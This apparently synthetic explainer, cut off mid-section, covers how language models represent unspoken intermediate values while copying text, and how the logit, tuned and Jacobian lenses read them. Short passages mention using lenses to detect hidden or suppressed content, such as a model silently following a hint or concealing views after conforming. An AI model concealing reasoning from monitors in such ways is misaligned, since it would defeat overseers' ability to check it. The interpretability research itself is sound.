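# How language models represent instructed intermediate values while copying text

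## What it means for a language model to hold a value while writing something else

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and a prompt can give it two tasks at once. For example, a prompt might ask the model to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on evaluating 3² − 2. The model writes the sentence, but neither the intermediate value 9 nor the answer 7 appears in the output, so a reader who hadn't seen the prompt would have no reason to suspect that it involved arithmetic.

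Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a tool that turns the model's internal activity into a ranked list of words. When they applied it partway through the word "crookedly", they found traces of the arithmetic. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes the mathematics as happening "entirely internally".

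To say that the model held the number seven in mind while it wrote about a painting is to make two claims: that the model worked something out, and that it kept the result somewhere until it finished the sentence. Both may be true, but the output supports neither, and a trace in the activations doesn't directly establish them.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Sonnet 4.5 splits "crookedly" into several tokens, the last two of which are "ook" and "edly". The model takes all the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how likely it is to come next. A selection step picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. At the point where Gurnee and colleagues took their reading, the model had just written "ook" and was about to write "edly".

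The models in question are transformers. For every token position, in the prompt and in the output alike, a transformer keeps a long vector of numbers, the *residual stream*. At the bottom of the network this vector encodes little more than which token stands at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the *unembedding matrix* W_U, which yields one score for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving out some rescaling, the whole thing is

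x_(ℓ+1) = x_ℓ + (what the next layer adds), and scores = W_U · x_final.

The vector at "ook" starts out representing roughly "this token is ook" and ends up representing "edly comes next". Anything else the model computes at that position has to happen between those two points. Researchers often give the layer of a measurement as a depth from 0 (input) to 100 (output), so that models with different numbers of layers can be compared on the same scale.

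In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat the residual stream as a communication channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can write to different sets of directions without interfering with each other. What a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. They also found that the unembedding interacts mostly with a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, and saw hints that some components only delete what others wrote. A vector that eventually predicts "edly" could therefore carry a seven through some of the layers without revealing it in the output, because the seven could sit in directions that barely affect the scores, or a later layer could delete it.

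Each layer has two parts. One, the MLP block, works on a single position at a time. The other is attention, and attention is the only part that moves information between positions. A layer contains many attention heads working in parallel. At position i, a head assigns a weight A_ij to each position j up to and including its own, and then adds to the vector at i

W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

which is a weighted mix of what it reads at those positions, passed through two fixed matrices that determine which features get read and how they get written. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separate matters: the weights settle where the information comes from, and the matrices settle what moves. One head might fetch the identity of a word from some earlier position while another fetches something quite different from the same place.

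An attention head can read only from its own position and earlier ones. It reads each vector as it stood just before the head's own layer, so it can't read anything computed deeper in the network.

### How a transformer copies a sentence

The best-understood way for a transformer to copy text is the *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues found in small two-layer models without MLP blocks. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. The head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head promotes "sat".

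The circuit needs two heads in different layers. In the painting example, a *previous-token head* would process the source sentence in the prompt and write into the vector at "edly" that the preceding token was "ook". When the model later reaches "ook" in its own copy, an induction head in a later layer would match that token against the stored information, put most of its attention weight on the "edly" in the prompt, and raise the score of "edly". A single layer can't do this because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, the token to be copied and the later repeat of its predecessor initially share no information.

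Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated string of random tokens. During the repeat, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's first occurrence, and its output must make that token more likely. Random strings are a good test because memorised phrases don't help predict them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) scores every head in a model from 0 to 1 on the attention criterion, averaging over 1,000 random sequences.

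Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence of induction heads' role in copying for small models, but mostly correlational evidence for large ones. Later work has partly filled this gap. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting patterned token sequences, and badly impaired a 3-billion-parameter model. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the mechanism gets more complicated in larger models but still retrieves by matching a repeated stretch of text.

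One complication bears directly on the painting. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, studied four open models of roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters and found two kinds of copying head. Token induction heads copy the next token, as above. Concept induction heads attend to the *end* of a multi-token word and carry over the word as a unit of meaning. When the researchers disabled 32 token induction heads in Llama-2-7b and asked for a verbatim copy of a sentence, the model produced a paraphrase, with the sense intact and some of the wording changed. (Disabling concept heads instead damaged translation and left verbatim copying alone. For one of the four models, Pythia, the results of disabling token heads were less clear-cut.)

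When a language model copies ordinary prose, it probably represents the meaning of the words as well as the tokens, so it would not be surprising to find a concept like "crooked" or "painting" active while the model is partway through writing "crookedly". It would be more surprising to find arithmetic active there.

Copying is a good setting for the experiment because the source sentence fixes the next token. A transformer uses its final vector to predict the next token, and much of what appears in its activations is there because the model is about to say it. If the prompt is "3² − 2 =", a seven in the upper layers shows little more than that the model is about to answer 7. But a seven at "ook" during copying doesn't help predict "edly", so it can't be a forecast of that output. This argument requires only that the copying be reliable, whichever heads do it in Sonnet 4.5. In a related experiment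 by Gurnee and colleagues, where the model was instructed to think or not to think about a named thing, it copied its sentence perfectly in every trial.

Copying doesn't rule out every other explanation, though. The model might be preparing for a later question about the sum, which would be a kind of prediction, but not of the next token. Words in the prompt can also affect the model's representations at later positions. Since the prompt contains digits and an instruction to calculate, general signs of arithmetic at those positions would be weak evidence that the model had calculated anything. Nine and seven are better evidence because they appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Even then, the model may simply recall that three squared is nine, so "worked out" has to include recalling a step.

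### What may be present at one copied token

We might find at least four different things at the token "ook", and much of the confusion about silent calculation comes from mistaking one for another.

The *surface text* is the text the model is copying. This includes the token "ook", the upcoming "edly", and the meaning of "crookedly" and perhaps of the sentence around it. All of this would be present without a second instruction. Whatever the second instruction adds is *held content*, at least in the loose sense that it is present but the model isn't writing it.

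A *task representation* is activity that stands for the operation, such as arithmetic in general or imagining, and need not involve any particular number. A model could represent that the prompt asks for a calculation without performing it. Researchers make a similar distinction when studying how models learn from examples in a prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate, such as turning words into their opposites.

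An *intermediate value* is a result that the model needs to reach the answer but doesn't write down. Here it is nine. The *final result* is seven, and in this experiment the model doesn't write that down either. In most studies of multi-step reasoning inside a model, the model writes the final answer, so a researcher can check it.

Gurnee and colleagues also told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the same sentence. That task has a topic and an activity (imagining) but no steps, so there is no intermediate value to look for. Arithmetic is the more demanding case because it has a right answer and a known route to it. Finding "arithmetic" at "ook" would show that the model represents the task. Finding seven would suggest that the model did the sum somewhere, by some route. Finding nine as well would show that a step of the expected route is present, but not whether the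 model used nine to get seven.

### Stored once, or worked out at every token

A transformer does not have to hold a value the way a person does. A person doing this exercise would work out seven, then keep it in mind while writing, and would feel the effort.

The vector at "ook" starts at the first layer with the token "ook" and very little else, rather than continuing from the previous token's vector. Information from earlier positions can reach it only through the text itself or through attention. A model that writes out its reasoning can write "nine" and use it later, but here the text is a sentence about a painting, so any trace of 3² − 2 at "ook" depends on attention having brought information from earlier positions. It isn't obvious how much of the calculation was already complete when that information arrived.

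One possibility is that the model does the sum once, perhaps while it is still reading the instruction, and leaves the result in the residual stream at that position. Attention heads at each copied token could then retrieve the seven, since earlier positions stay readable for as long as they remain in the context. Gurnee and colleagues point out that human working memory fades within seconds, whereas a transformer can retrieve any earlier internal state, provided that an earlier layer computed it, so it does not need to keep passing its state along.

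Alternatively, attention might fetch the problem itself. Heads at "ook" would pick up the 3, the square and the minus 2 from the instruction, and the layers above would compute nine and then seven. The model would then repeat the whole computation at the next token, so it would retain the instruction but not the value. Mixtures are also possible. A position might fetch a nine that was already computed and do only the subtraction itself, or each copied token might take the value from the one before.

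A reading at one token may not distinguish a fresh calculation from a stored result. A fresh calculation should show nine at some depth and seven deeper, but a stored result can produce the same order. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model did the sum back at the instruction, reaching nine at depth 50 and seven at depth 60. A head can read an earlier position only as it stood just before the head's own layer, so the heads at "ook" could fetch the nine no earlier than depth 50 and the seven no earlier than depth 60. Nine would then appear before seven at "ook" too, even though the model did no arithmetic there.

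When the model represents a nine or a seven at a copied token, did attention move the already computed value from an earlier position, or did the layers at that token compute it from the instruction?

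## Reading an unspoken value from the activations

Researchers need a way to detect a nine at "ook" before they can ask how it got there. The residual stream at "ook" is a vector of thousands of unlabelled numbers, and a concept usually spreads across many of them. The methods in this section all assume that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of such vectors, but they find that direction in different ways. Under this assumption, the further the vector extends in the direction for nine, the more strongly nine is present.

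### Linear probes

A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples. To build one for "this text is in Spanish", a researcher collects activations from Spanish and non-Spanish passages and fits weights w and an offset b so that the score

w · h + b

is high for the Spanish passages and low for the others. (Here h is the residual-stream vector at one layer and position, the x of the previous section.) To read a quantity, the researcher fits the same formula to the quantity itself. This works for numbers: linear probes can recover number values from a language model's activations, so some weighted sum of the vector's entries tracks the value.

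A probe might therefore find the seven at "ook". But someone must first decide to look for a number and gather labelled examples, and a probe fitted to numbers in the text may not work on a number that the model worked out but never wrote. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial on Anthropic's work, also points out that a successful probe shows only that the information is decodable, not that the model uses it.

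A lens doesn't need labels. It scores every token in the vocabulary, so "nine" can score highly even if nobody was looking for it.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The *logit lens*, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, involves no fitting at all. It treats a vector from the middle of the network as if it were the final one:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling step, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is what the model would predict if every layer after ℓ added nothing.

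The tutorial tries this on Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the lower of the layers it examines, the top tokens are continuations like "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent a concept along the same direction as the output does. This is often reasonable in later layers, but much less so in earlier ones. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises earlier findings that the logit lens favours some tokens over others, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

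The *tuned lens* was designed to fix this. For each layer, researchers train a matrix and an offset that transform the vector before the unembedding step, so that the readout matches the model's final output distribution as closely as possible. The readout is then the best estimate, from that layer, of the model's final prediction.

The tuned lens's target, the model's eventual prediction, is the wrong one for finding held content. At "ook" the eventual prediction is "edly", so a perfect tuned lens would show "edly" at every depth and never show seven. Gurnee and colleagues saw this kind of failure on a question whose answer is "red" and whose unspoken intermediate is Mars. The tuned lens gave "red" from depth 38 onward. Mars appeared in some layers, but ranked below the likely outputs. They also found that in the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect, and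 nearly all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the offset. The offset is the same for every input, so at those depths the tuned lens mostly reflected which tokens are likely in general.

### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, estimates what the model would become more likely to say, now or later, if we slightly strengthened some part of an activation.

A change to the vector h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at position t. Attention also carries the change to later positions t′, where it alters the final vectors h_final,t′. If the change is small enough, its effects are proportional to it, and the Jacobian matrix ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t gives the proportions. The entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final vector per unit of change in entry j of h_ℓ,t.

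Gurnee and colleagues compute these matrices on 1,000 ordinary text sequences of 128 tokens each and average them:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t over positions t, positions t′ ≥ t, and prompts

This gives one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above. The readout is

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

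A toy example shows what the extra matrix J does. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, with unembedding rows seven = (1, 0) and edly = (0, 1), and the activation is h = (0.2, 0.9). Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "seven" a score of 0.2 and "edly" a score of 0.9, or 33% and 67% after softmax, so it ranks "edly" first. If J swaps the two coordinates, then J h = (0.9, 0.2), and the J-lens ranks "seven" first.

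A matrix like this J would mean that the model represents seven in the second coordinate at this layer, and that later layers usually move it to the first, where the unembedding matrix reads it. The logit lens treats the second coordinate as if it were already in output form, so it decodes the seven as "edly". The copying heads in later layers can still raise the score for "edly", so the model may write it on this prompt. J doesn't include their contribution here because it is an average over other text.

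#### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output the word for an active concept with the effects of how that prompt uses the concept. Suppose an activation represents the number nine. Strengthening that representation makes "seven" more likely if the prompt then calls for subtracting two, or "ten" if it calls for adding one. In either case, "nine" may also become slightly more likely, because the model could eventually output that number.

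Suppose ten prompts each do something different with the nine, and each gives a different result. With invented figures, nudging the activation raises the score of a prompt's result by 1 and the score of "nine" by 0.3. The result ranks first on any single prompt. Averaged over all ten, each result gets 0.1 while "nine" keeps its 0.3, so "nine" ranks first. Averaging therefore favours what the model *could* output about the activation across many contexts over what it is about to output in this one.

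This matters even more for copying. Representing seven at the token "ook" doesn't help the model predict "edly", so a Jacobian for the next token alone would reveal very little about seven. The averaged Jacobian can reveal more because the same direction affects whether the model outputs "seven" in other text.

#### Is a Jacobian really different from a regression?

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, suggests why the J-lens does better than the tuned lens. The tuned lens uses regression to predict what the final layer will probably contain, given that the model is now thinking about basketball, so it also picks up whatever tends to follow from that thought. The J-lens uses a Jacobian, which measures what would change if the model were thinking very slightly more about basketball. A change this small doesn't set off any further processing, so the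 readout stays closer to what the activation contains now.

The mathematics makes this contrast less clean.

 

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the rest of the network as a function f from an activation to the average of the final vectors at that position and after it. Integration by parts turns the average slope of f into a correlation:

E[∂f/∂h] = −E[f(h) · (∇ log p(h))ᵀ]

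where p is the probability density of the activations. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then ∇ log p(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and the right-hand side becomes Cov(f(h), h) Σ⁻¹. That is exactly the slope of the best linear regression of f on h. For Gaussian activations, then, an average Jacobian and a regression onto the same target are the same matrix.

Real activations aren't Gaussian, and the final vectors depend on the rest of the context as well as on h, so the two can differ in practice. The tuned lens also has a different target, because it learns to match only the next-token prediction, whereas the J-lens also covers later positions. That target, rather than regression itself, may explain some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip to the output.

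It is unclear how much the later positions contribute. The review credits them with most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens, while Gurnee and colleagues say that their qualitative results hold up when they count only the current position. Yan and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model, by counting the layer-and-position cells in which a known intermediate reached the top ten. The full lens averaged 18.7 cells, compared with 17.1 using only the same-position Jacobians and 15.0 without them, so the same-position and later-position Jacobians seem to carry much of the same information.

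#### The recipe in practice

The default lens for Sonnet 4.5 differs slightly from the formula. It stops at the penultimate layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. *REVEAL* (2026) notes that the official code also sums over the target positions t′ instead of averaging. For sequences of equal length, this only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which the normalisation step largely removes.

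Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses, and that adding more brought modest gains. The backward passes take the most compute, since each prompt needs one for every dimension of the residual stream.

### The J-space and its share of the activation

Each row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ is the *J-lens vector* for one token in the vocabulary. Its dot product with an activation gives that token's score, up to normalisation. In the toy case, the vector for "seven" is (0, 1) and the vector for "edly" is (1, 0).

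A real model's vocabulary has more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so its J-lens vectors typically span the whole stream. We could then write any activation as a sum of J-lens vectors in many different ways, so a sum is informative about the activation's contents only if it has few terms.

Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the *J-space* as the set of all sums of at most k J-lens vectors with nonnegative coefficients. They usually keep k at 25 or below, roughly the number of vectors they found meaningfully active at once. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. It isn't a subspace or a separate part of the network.

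The gradient pursuit algorithm finds an activation's J-space component by searching for the few vectors and coefficients that best approximate the activation. The remainder is the non-J-space component. In the toy case, h = 0.9 · (0, 1) + 0.2 · (1, 0). With one vector (k = 1), the J-space component is the "seven" part, (0, 0.9), and the remainder is (0.2, 0). On real activations, gradient pursuit gives a less repetitive list than the ordinary ranking, in which several closely related words can all score highly.

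In the toy case, the J-space component makes up about 95% of the squared length of h. The share is far smaller in Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues found that the sparse sum explained at most 10 percentage points more of the activations' variance than an equally large set of random directions. They also built vectors for individual concepts by asking the model to talk about each concept and subtracting the average over other concepts. Even for these vectors, the median share was only 6 to 7%.

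The tutorial warns against reading this as 10% of the model's dimensions or information. Variance measures how much the activations vary along certain directions, and a small component can still matter a great deal to what the model does. But most of what varies in an activation does lie outside the J-space, so if "seven" doesn't appear in a readout, the model may still represent seven in a form the J-lens doesn't pick up.

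### Comparing the lenses on known intermediates

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. In each prompt, the model has to work out a concept, which the researchers know in advance, that appears neither in the input nor as the predicted output. The sets cover multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry, and typos.

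*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* is a post that builds similar sets for open models. In its examples, a passage about strangers whispering and holding up their phones should evoke "fame", the misspelling "resturant" should evoke "restaurant", and a couplet's first line that ends in "fog" should evoke a rhyme such as "dog".

For each prompt, the researchers apply the lens at one chosen token. An intermediate counts as recovered at k if it is among the top k tokens at any layer, and *pass@k* is the fraction of intermediates recovered. They combine pass@k across values of k into a single score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the intermediate first.

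The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multi-hop questions and associations but large on the other four, including order of operations, the set most similar to 3² − 2. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens meant to predict the next token is unlikely to show anything else.

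The individual readouts suggest why the logit lens performs worse than the J-lens. On the Mars question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below depth 58 it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". On a mental-arithmetic prompt, both lenses showed nine and then seven, but only the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. So the evidence for the two numbers doesn't depend on the Jacobian correction, although the evidence for the task representation seems to.

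Pass@k measures how often a lens finds the right word, but not how often it shows a wrong one. It also doesn't measure whether the word appears at the right depth, since a hit at any layer counts. In a separate test, Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the lens vectors and found that the J-lens directions affect the model's answers more than those of the other lenses.

### Values that take more than one token

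The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly show a concept that takes several tokens to write. In a scenario involving blackmail it showed only "black", and when the intermediate was photosynthesis, the closest token it showed was "phot". "Nine" and "seven" avoid this problem because each is a single token. According to the review, many models split numbers into separate digits, so a model might represent twenty-two even though it has no single token for it.

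Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the *template lens*, they took about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that lead up to each word w and stop just before it. They then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages to get μ_w, and computed

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The vector t_w is the direction that best separates contexts where the model is about to say w from contexts where it isn't. The Gaussian argument above is the reason to expect it to resemble a J-lens vector.

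On 126 multi-hop prompts with intermediates of one to four tokens, the J-lens did sharply worse as the intermediate got longer, while the template lens's performance stayed roughly the same. But in early layers the template lens sometimes gives the answer instead of the intermediate, as the tuned lens does, and a few words rank highly on many transcripts where they seem irrelevant. It also needs a few hundred runs of the model per word, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

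The *oracle lens* doesn't need a fixed list. One auxiliary model learns to turn any phrase into a template vector. A second, the oracle, learns through reinforcement learning to propose phrases whose vectors add up to approximately the activation. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the oracle's phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance on held-out transcripts. This figure isn't comparable with the 10% for the J-space because it is for whitened activations, which have been rescaled so that no direction dominates.

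Gurnee and colleagues include the copying task among their nine examples of oracle readouts, which they present as cases where the oracle reveals content that isn't apparent in the text. Haiku 4.5 copied the painting sentence while instructed to evaluate 3² − 2, and they took ten four-token phrases from the oracle at "cr", the start of "crookedly". This is a single readout, from a different model and token than the Sonnet 4.5 reading at "ook", so it illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often it works. They found that the oracle's phrases look like continuations of the text at most positions, while commentary on the situation tends to appear at punctuation and line breaks.

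### What other researchers found on open models

Anthropic released code for the J-lens, and Neuronpedia, a public interpretability site, hosts fitted lenses for open models. This has let other researchers test the method without access to Claude.

The review's author and two collaborators fitted a lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts and report that they replicated several of the experiments. They also noticed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence" when the text was ambiguous, such as a line that might come from a poem. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for such phrases. If an English-centred model represents the same thing, its J-lens may have no single token for it.

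Other results are more modest. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for tokens that the Italian model Minerva-7B represents but suppresses. Between depths 61 and 94, the J-lens found them on 25 prompts and the logit lens on 21, and the gaps at other depths were similarly small. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. Building the lens from only the largest 10% of pairs raised their count for order-of-operations prompts from 12.8 cells to 18.3. They describe the work as in progress.

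*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, reports that the J-lens ranked the model's next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues had also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at this, and they attribute that to what the lens is designed for. The J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to explain this way. However, neither test looks for an unspoken intermediate value, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

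The post also points out that a lens can score well simply by favouring common tokens, so a word near the top of a readout needs a comparison. *Silent Dissent* (2026), which looks for facts that a model still represents after it conforms to a majority, counts how often the relevant word reaches the top 100 and subtracts the rate for a control word. For the painting, the equivalent check would be whether "seven" ranks higher than "six" or "eight", and whether it still does when the sum has a different answer.

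According to the review, the J-lens will probably produce false positives and is more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. A reader's comment on the review describes a test of whether the released Qwen2.5-7B lens can detect when a model silently follows a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a baseline that only counts words scored 0.690, a smaller lead than the criterion set in advance required.

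Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the J-lens favours "coherent" features, roughly those along which small disturbances grow consistently as they move through the network. A single average matrix would tend to lose a feature whose effect changes between contexts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tries to reduce this problem by sorting the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averaging the Jacobian separately for each cluster, and combining the results.

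#### Early layers

J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a network. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the lens fails at those depths or there is nothing there to read. Yan and colleagues give a reason to suspect the lens: the error from replacing the remaining layers with one matrix grows with the number of layers replaced.

The *R-lens* gives more direct evidence. It uses the same averaging, but treats certain nonlinear parts of the network as constants during the backward pass so that errors build up less. This doesn't change the model's activations. On the word "sushi", in a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens didn't show it until layer 14. On "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens had no advantage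 on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size up to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

These examples involve facts closely tied to the word at that position, so they may not apply to arithmetic during copying. But they show that a J-lens can miss readable content in early layers. If nine first appears in the J-lens at some layer at "ook", the model may already have represented it several layers earlier.

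## What appears while the model copies: the task, the steps and the answer

In the copying experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, the prompt contains a sentence for the model to write out and an instruction about what to concentrate on while writing it. Both worked examples use the sentence about the painting. The instruction is to concentrate on citrus fruits in one and to focus on evaluating 3² − 2 in the other.

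The researchers then choose one copied token, take its residual-stream vector at 25 evenly spaced layers, and apply the J-lens to each. This gives 25 ranked lists of words, labeled by depth. Both worked examples use the token "ook". The surrounding text has no connection with fruit or numbers, so if "lemon" appears in a list at this token, it didn't come from the sentence being copied.

The worked examples come from Sonnet 4.5. To see how often the effect occurs, the researchers ran many more trials on Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 and its larger Opus 4.5. Each model needs its own J-lens because the matrices J_ℓ are specific to that model's layers.

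### The sum at "ook"

When the model is told to evaluate 3² − 2, the lens's word lists from the lowest layers are noise. The first readable words are "arithmetic" and "math". "Nine" appears in higher layers, then "seven" higher still, with "answer" and "equals" nearby. In the last few layers, these words disappear and the lens shows "edly".

"Arithmetic", "math", "answer" and "equals" would fit any sum, so they are signs of a task representation. Nine and seven would be wrong for most other sums, and an echo of the prompt would more likely contain its 3 or 2.

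If a request for arithmetic only made number words in general more active, and the lens then showed two different ones from "one" to "ten" at random, it would show nine and then seven once in 90 tries. The pair is therefore fairly good evidence against that explanation for a single readout, though weaker than the 1-in-90 figure suggests, because Gurnee and colleagues chose which readout to display. The seven is more informative than the nine. "Three squared" and "nine" occur together in so much text that the nine could be a mere association, whereas no obvious association leads from the whole expression to seven.

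The transformer's structure also gives a reason to expect the nine. If one layer computes nine and a later layer subtracts two from it, the nine has to be in the residual stream in between, because everything that passes from one layer to the next goes through that stream. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* uses this argument to predict that a transformer should have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, even if that memory lacks some of the properties Anthropic attributes to the J-space. But the argument doesn't establish at which token the nine should appear, because the model could do the arithmetic while reading the instruction, in which case it wouldn't need a nine at "ook".

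A calculation that the model answers in its output is a useful comparison. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completes with 49. At the last token of the prompt, they tracked the numbers 21 (4 + 17), 42 (21 * 2) and 49 (the answer). None of them appears in the first third of the network. All three then rise in the rankings together until around depth 71, where 21 reaches first place. 42 reaches first place about eight points later, and 49, which is also the next token, does so only in the final layers.

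The seven at "ook" resembles the 21 and the 42 more than the 49. It appears before the final layers and is gone by the end, because the model isn't about to write it. Numbers from different stages of the sum rose up the list together before any of them reached the top, possibly because numbers in general had become more active. A seven at rank 50 would therefore be much weaker evidence than a seven at rank 1.

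### A held concept compared with a computed value

With the citrus instruction, the middle layers at "ook" show "fruit", "thoughts", "imagine", "thinking", "focused" and "imagery". "Orange" is the top word across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appears near it. The final layers again switch to "edly".

For both the sum and the fruit, words for the mental act tend to appear at lower layers than the content. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may register what kind of thinking it is doing before it registers the result. The quality of the evidence is rather different in the two cases, though.

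For citrus fruits, "orange", "lemon", "lime" and "grapefruit" would all have looked like successes, whereas changing the sum in the arithmetic task should change the final word in the list predictably.

The model may also get from "citrus" to "orange" by association alone. In another experiment, the model read a list of animals without being asked to think about the sea, and after the single word "shark" the J-lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". So "orange" at "ook" shows that the topic of the instruction has reached this token, but not that the model did much with it. "Orange" on its own would also be ambiguous, because it is a colour and the sentence is about a painting, but "lemon" and "fruit" make the fruit reading far more likely.

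The content also changes differently across layers in the two cases. "Orange" can stay at the top of the list for several layers because nothing has to replace it. In the sum, "seven" replaces "nine" in later layers. If "nine" stayed at the top, that would suggest that the model had stopped halfway through the calculation or had only recalled a familiar square.

Held content also appears in tasks other than copying. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply". While the model wrote the numbers from one to five, the lens showed "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness", until the final layers, where it showed the next token. It also showed "counting", "halfway" and "done", which are about the visible task and appear in neither the prompt nor the output. A model can therefore represent its progress through the text it is writing as well as what it is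 supposed to be thinking about. In the painting example, a stray word like "done" at a copied token might likewise refer to the sentence rather than the sum.

### Counting a line without copying it

In another example, the model reads text instead of copying it. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage of several lines and asked it to silently count the characters in each line. They applied the lens at the newline token after the second line, which is 40 characters long. The earlier layers show "lines", "sentence" and "length". Intermediate layers show "forty", along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty".

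The model is reading here, so it isn't producing any text that could compete with the count. It still predicts the next token at every position, but after a newline that token starts another line of prose, so "forty" would be a poor prediction. A forty at this position is therefore held content rather than a next-token prediction, like the seven at "ook", although the model may well be computing it for use if somebody asks for the count.

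The near misses make the readout look like an estimate. A person who counted characters one at a time and reached 40 would have no reason to think of 43. But a language model receives tokens of various lengths, not characters, and has to combine those lengths somehow, so one might expect the result to be spread over neighbouring numbers. Gurnee and colleagues mention no such neighbours around the seven at "ook".

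Whether a number appears depends on the task. When the researchers asked the model to continue a similar passage with the same line width, it broke its lines at about the right column, but no number words appeared in the lens anywhere in the prompt. When they asked for the length of a line instead, the model answered 46 and numbers appeared at twenty positions. The pattern was the same over eleven passages. The model must represent line length in some form to break its lines correctly, so the "forty" is probably a second, verbal version of that information, which appears when the task calls for a number.

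### Where in the network held content appears

The readouts from Sonnet 4.5 differ across three ranges of depth. Below about 38, the lists contain little that a person can interpret. From about 38 to 92, they contain held content and other abstract words about the context. Above 92, they show the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call these ranges sensory, workspace and motor, by analogy with the brain. The sampled layers are about four points apart, so the lower boundary could be anywhere between 33 and 38. Only two of the 25 sampled layers lie above the upper boundary.

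Several measurements support this division. They describe how the J-lens behaves in general and don't use the copying task.

*Next-token agreement* is the share of positions at which one of the lens's top few words is the token the model rates most likely to come next. It is close to zero through most of the lower layers, rises slightly at around depth 38, climbs slowly through the middle layers and jumps in the last few. That jump corresponds to the switch from "seven" to "edly".

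*Excess kurtosis* measures how far a few extreme scores stick out from the rest. For scores s with mean m and standard deviation σ, it is

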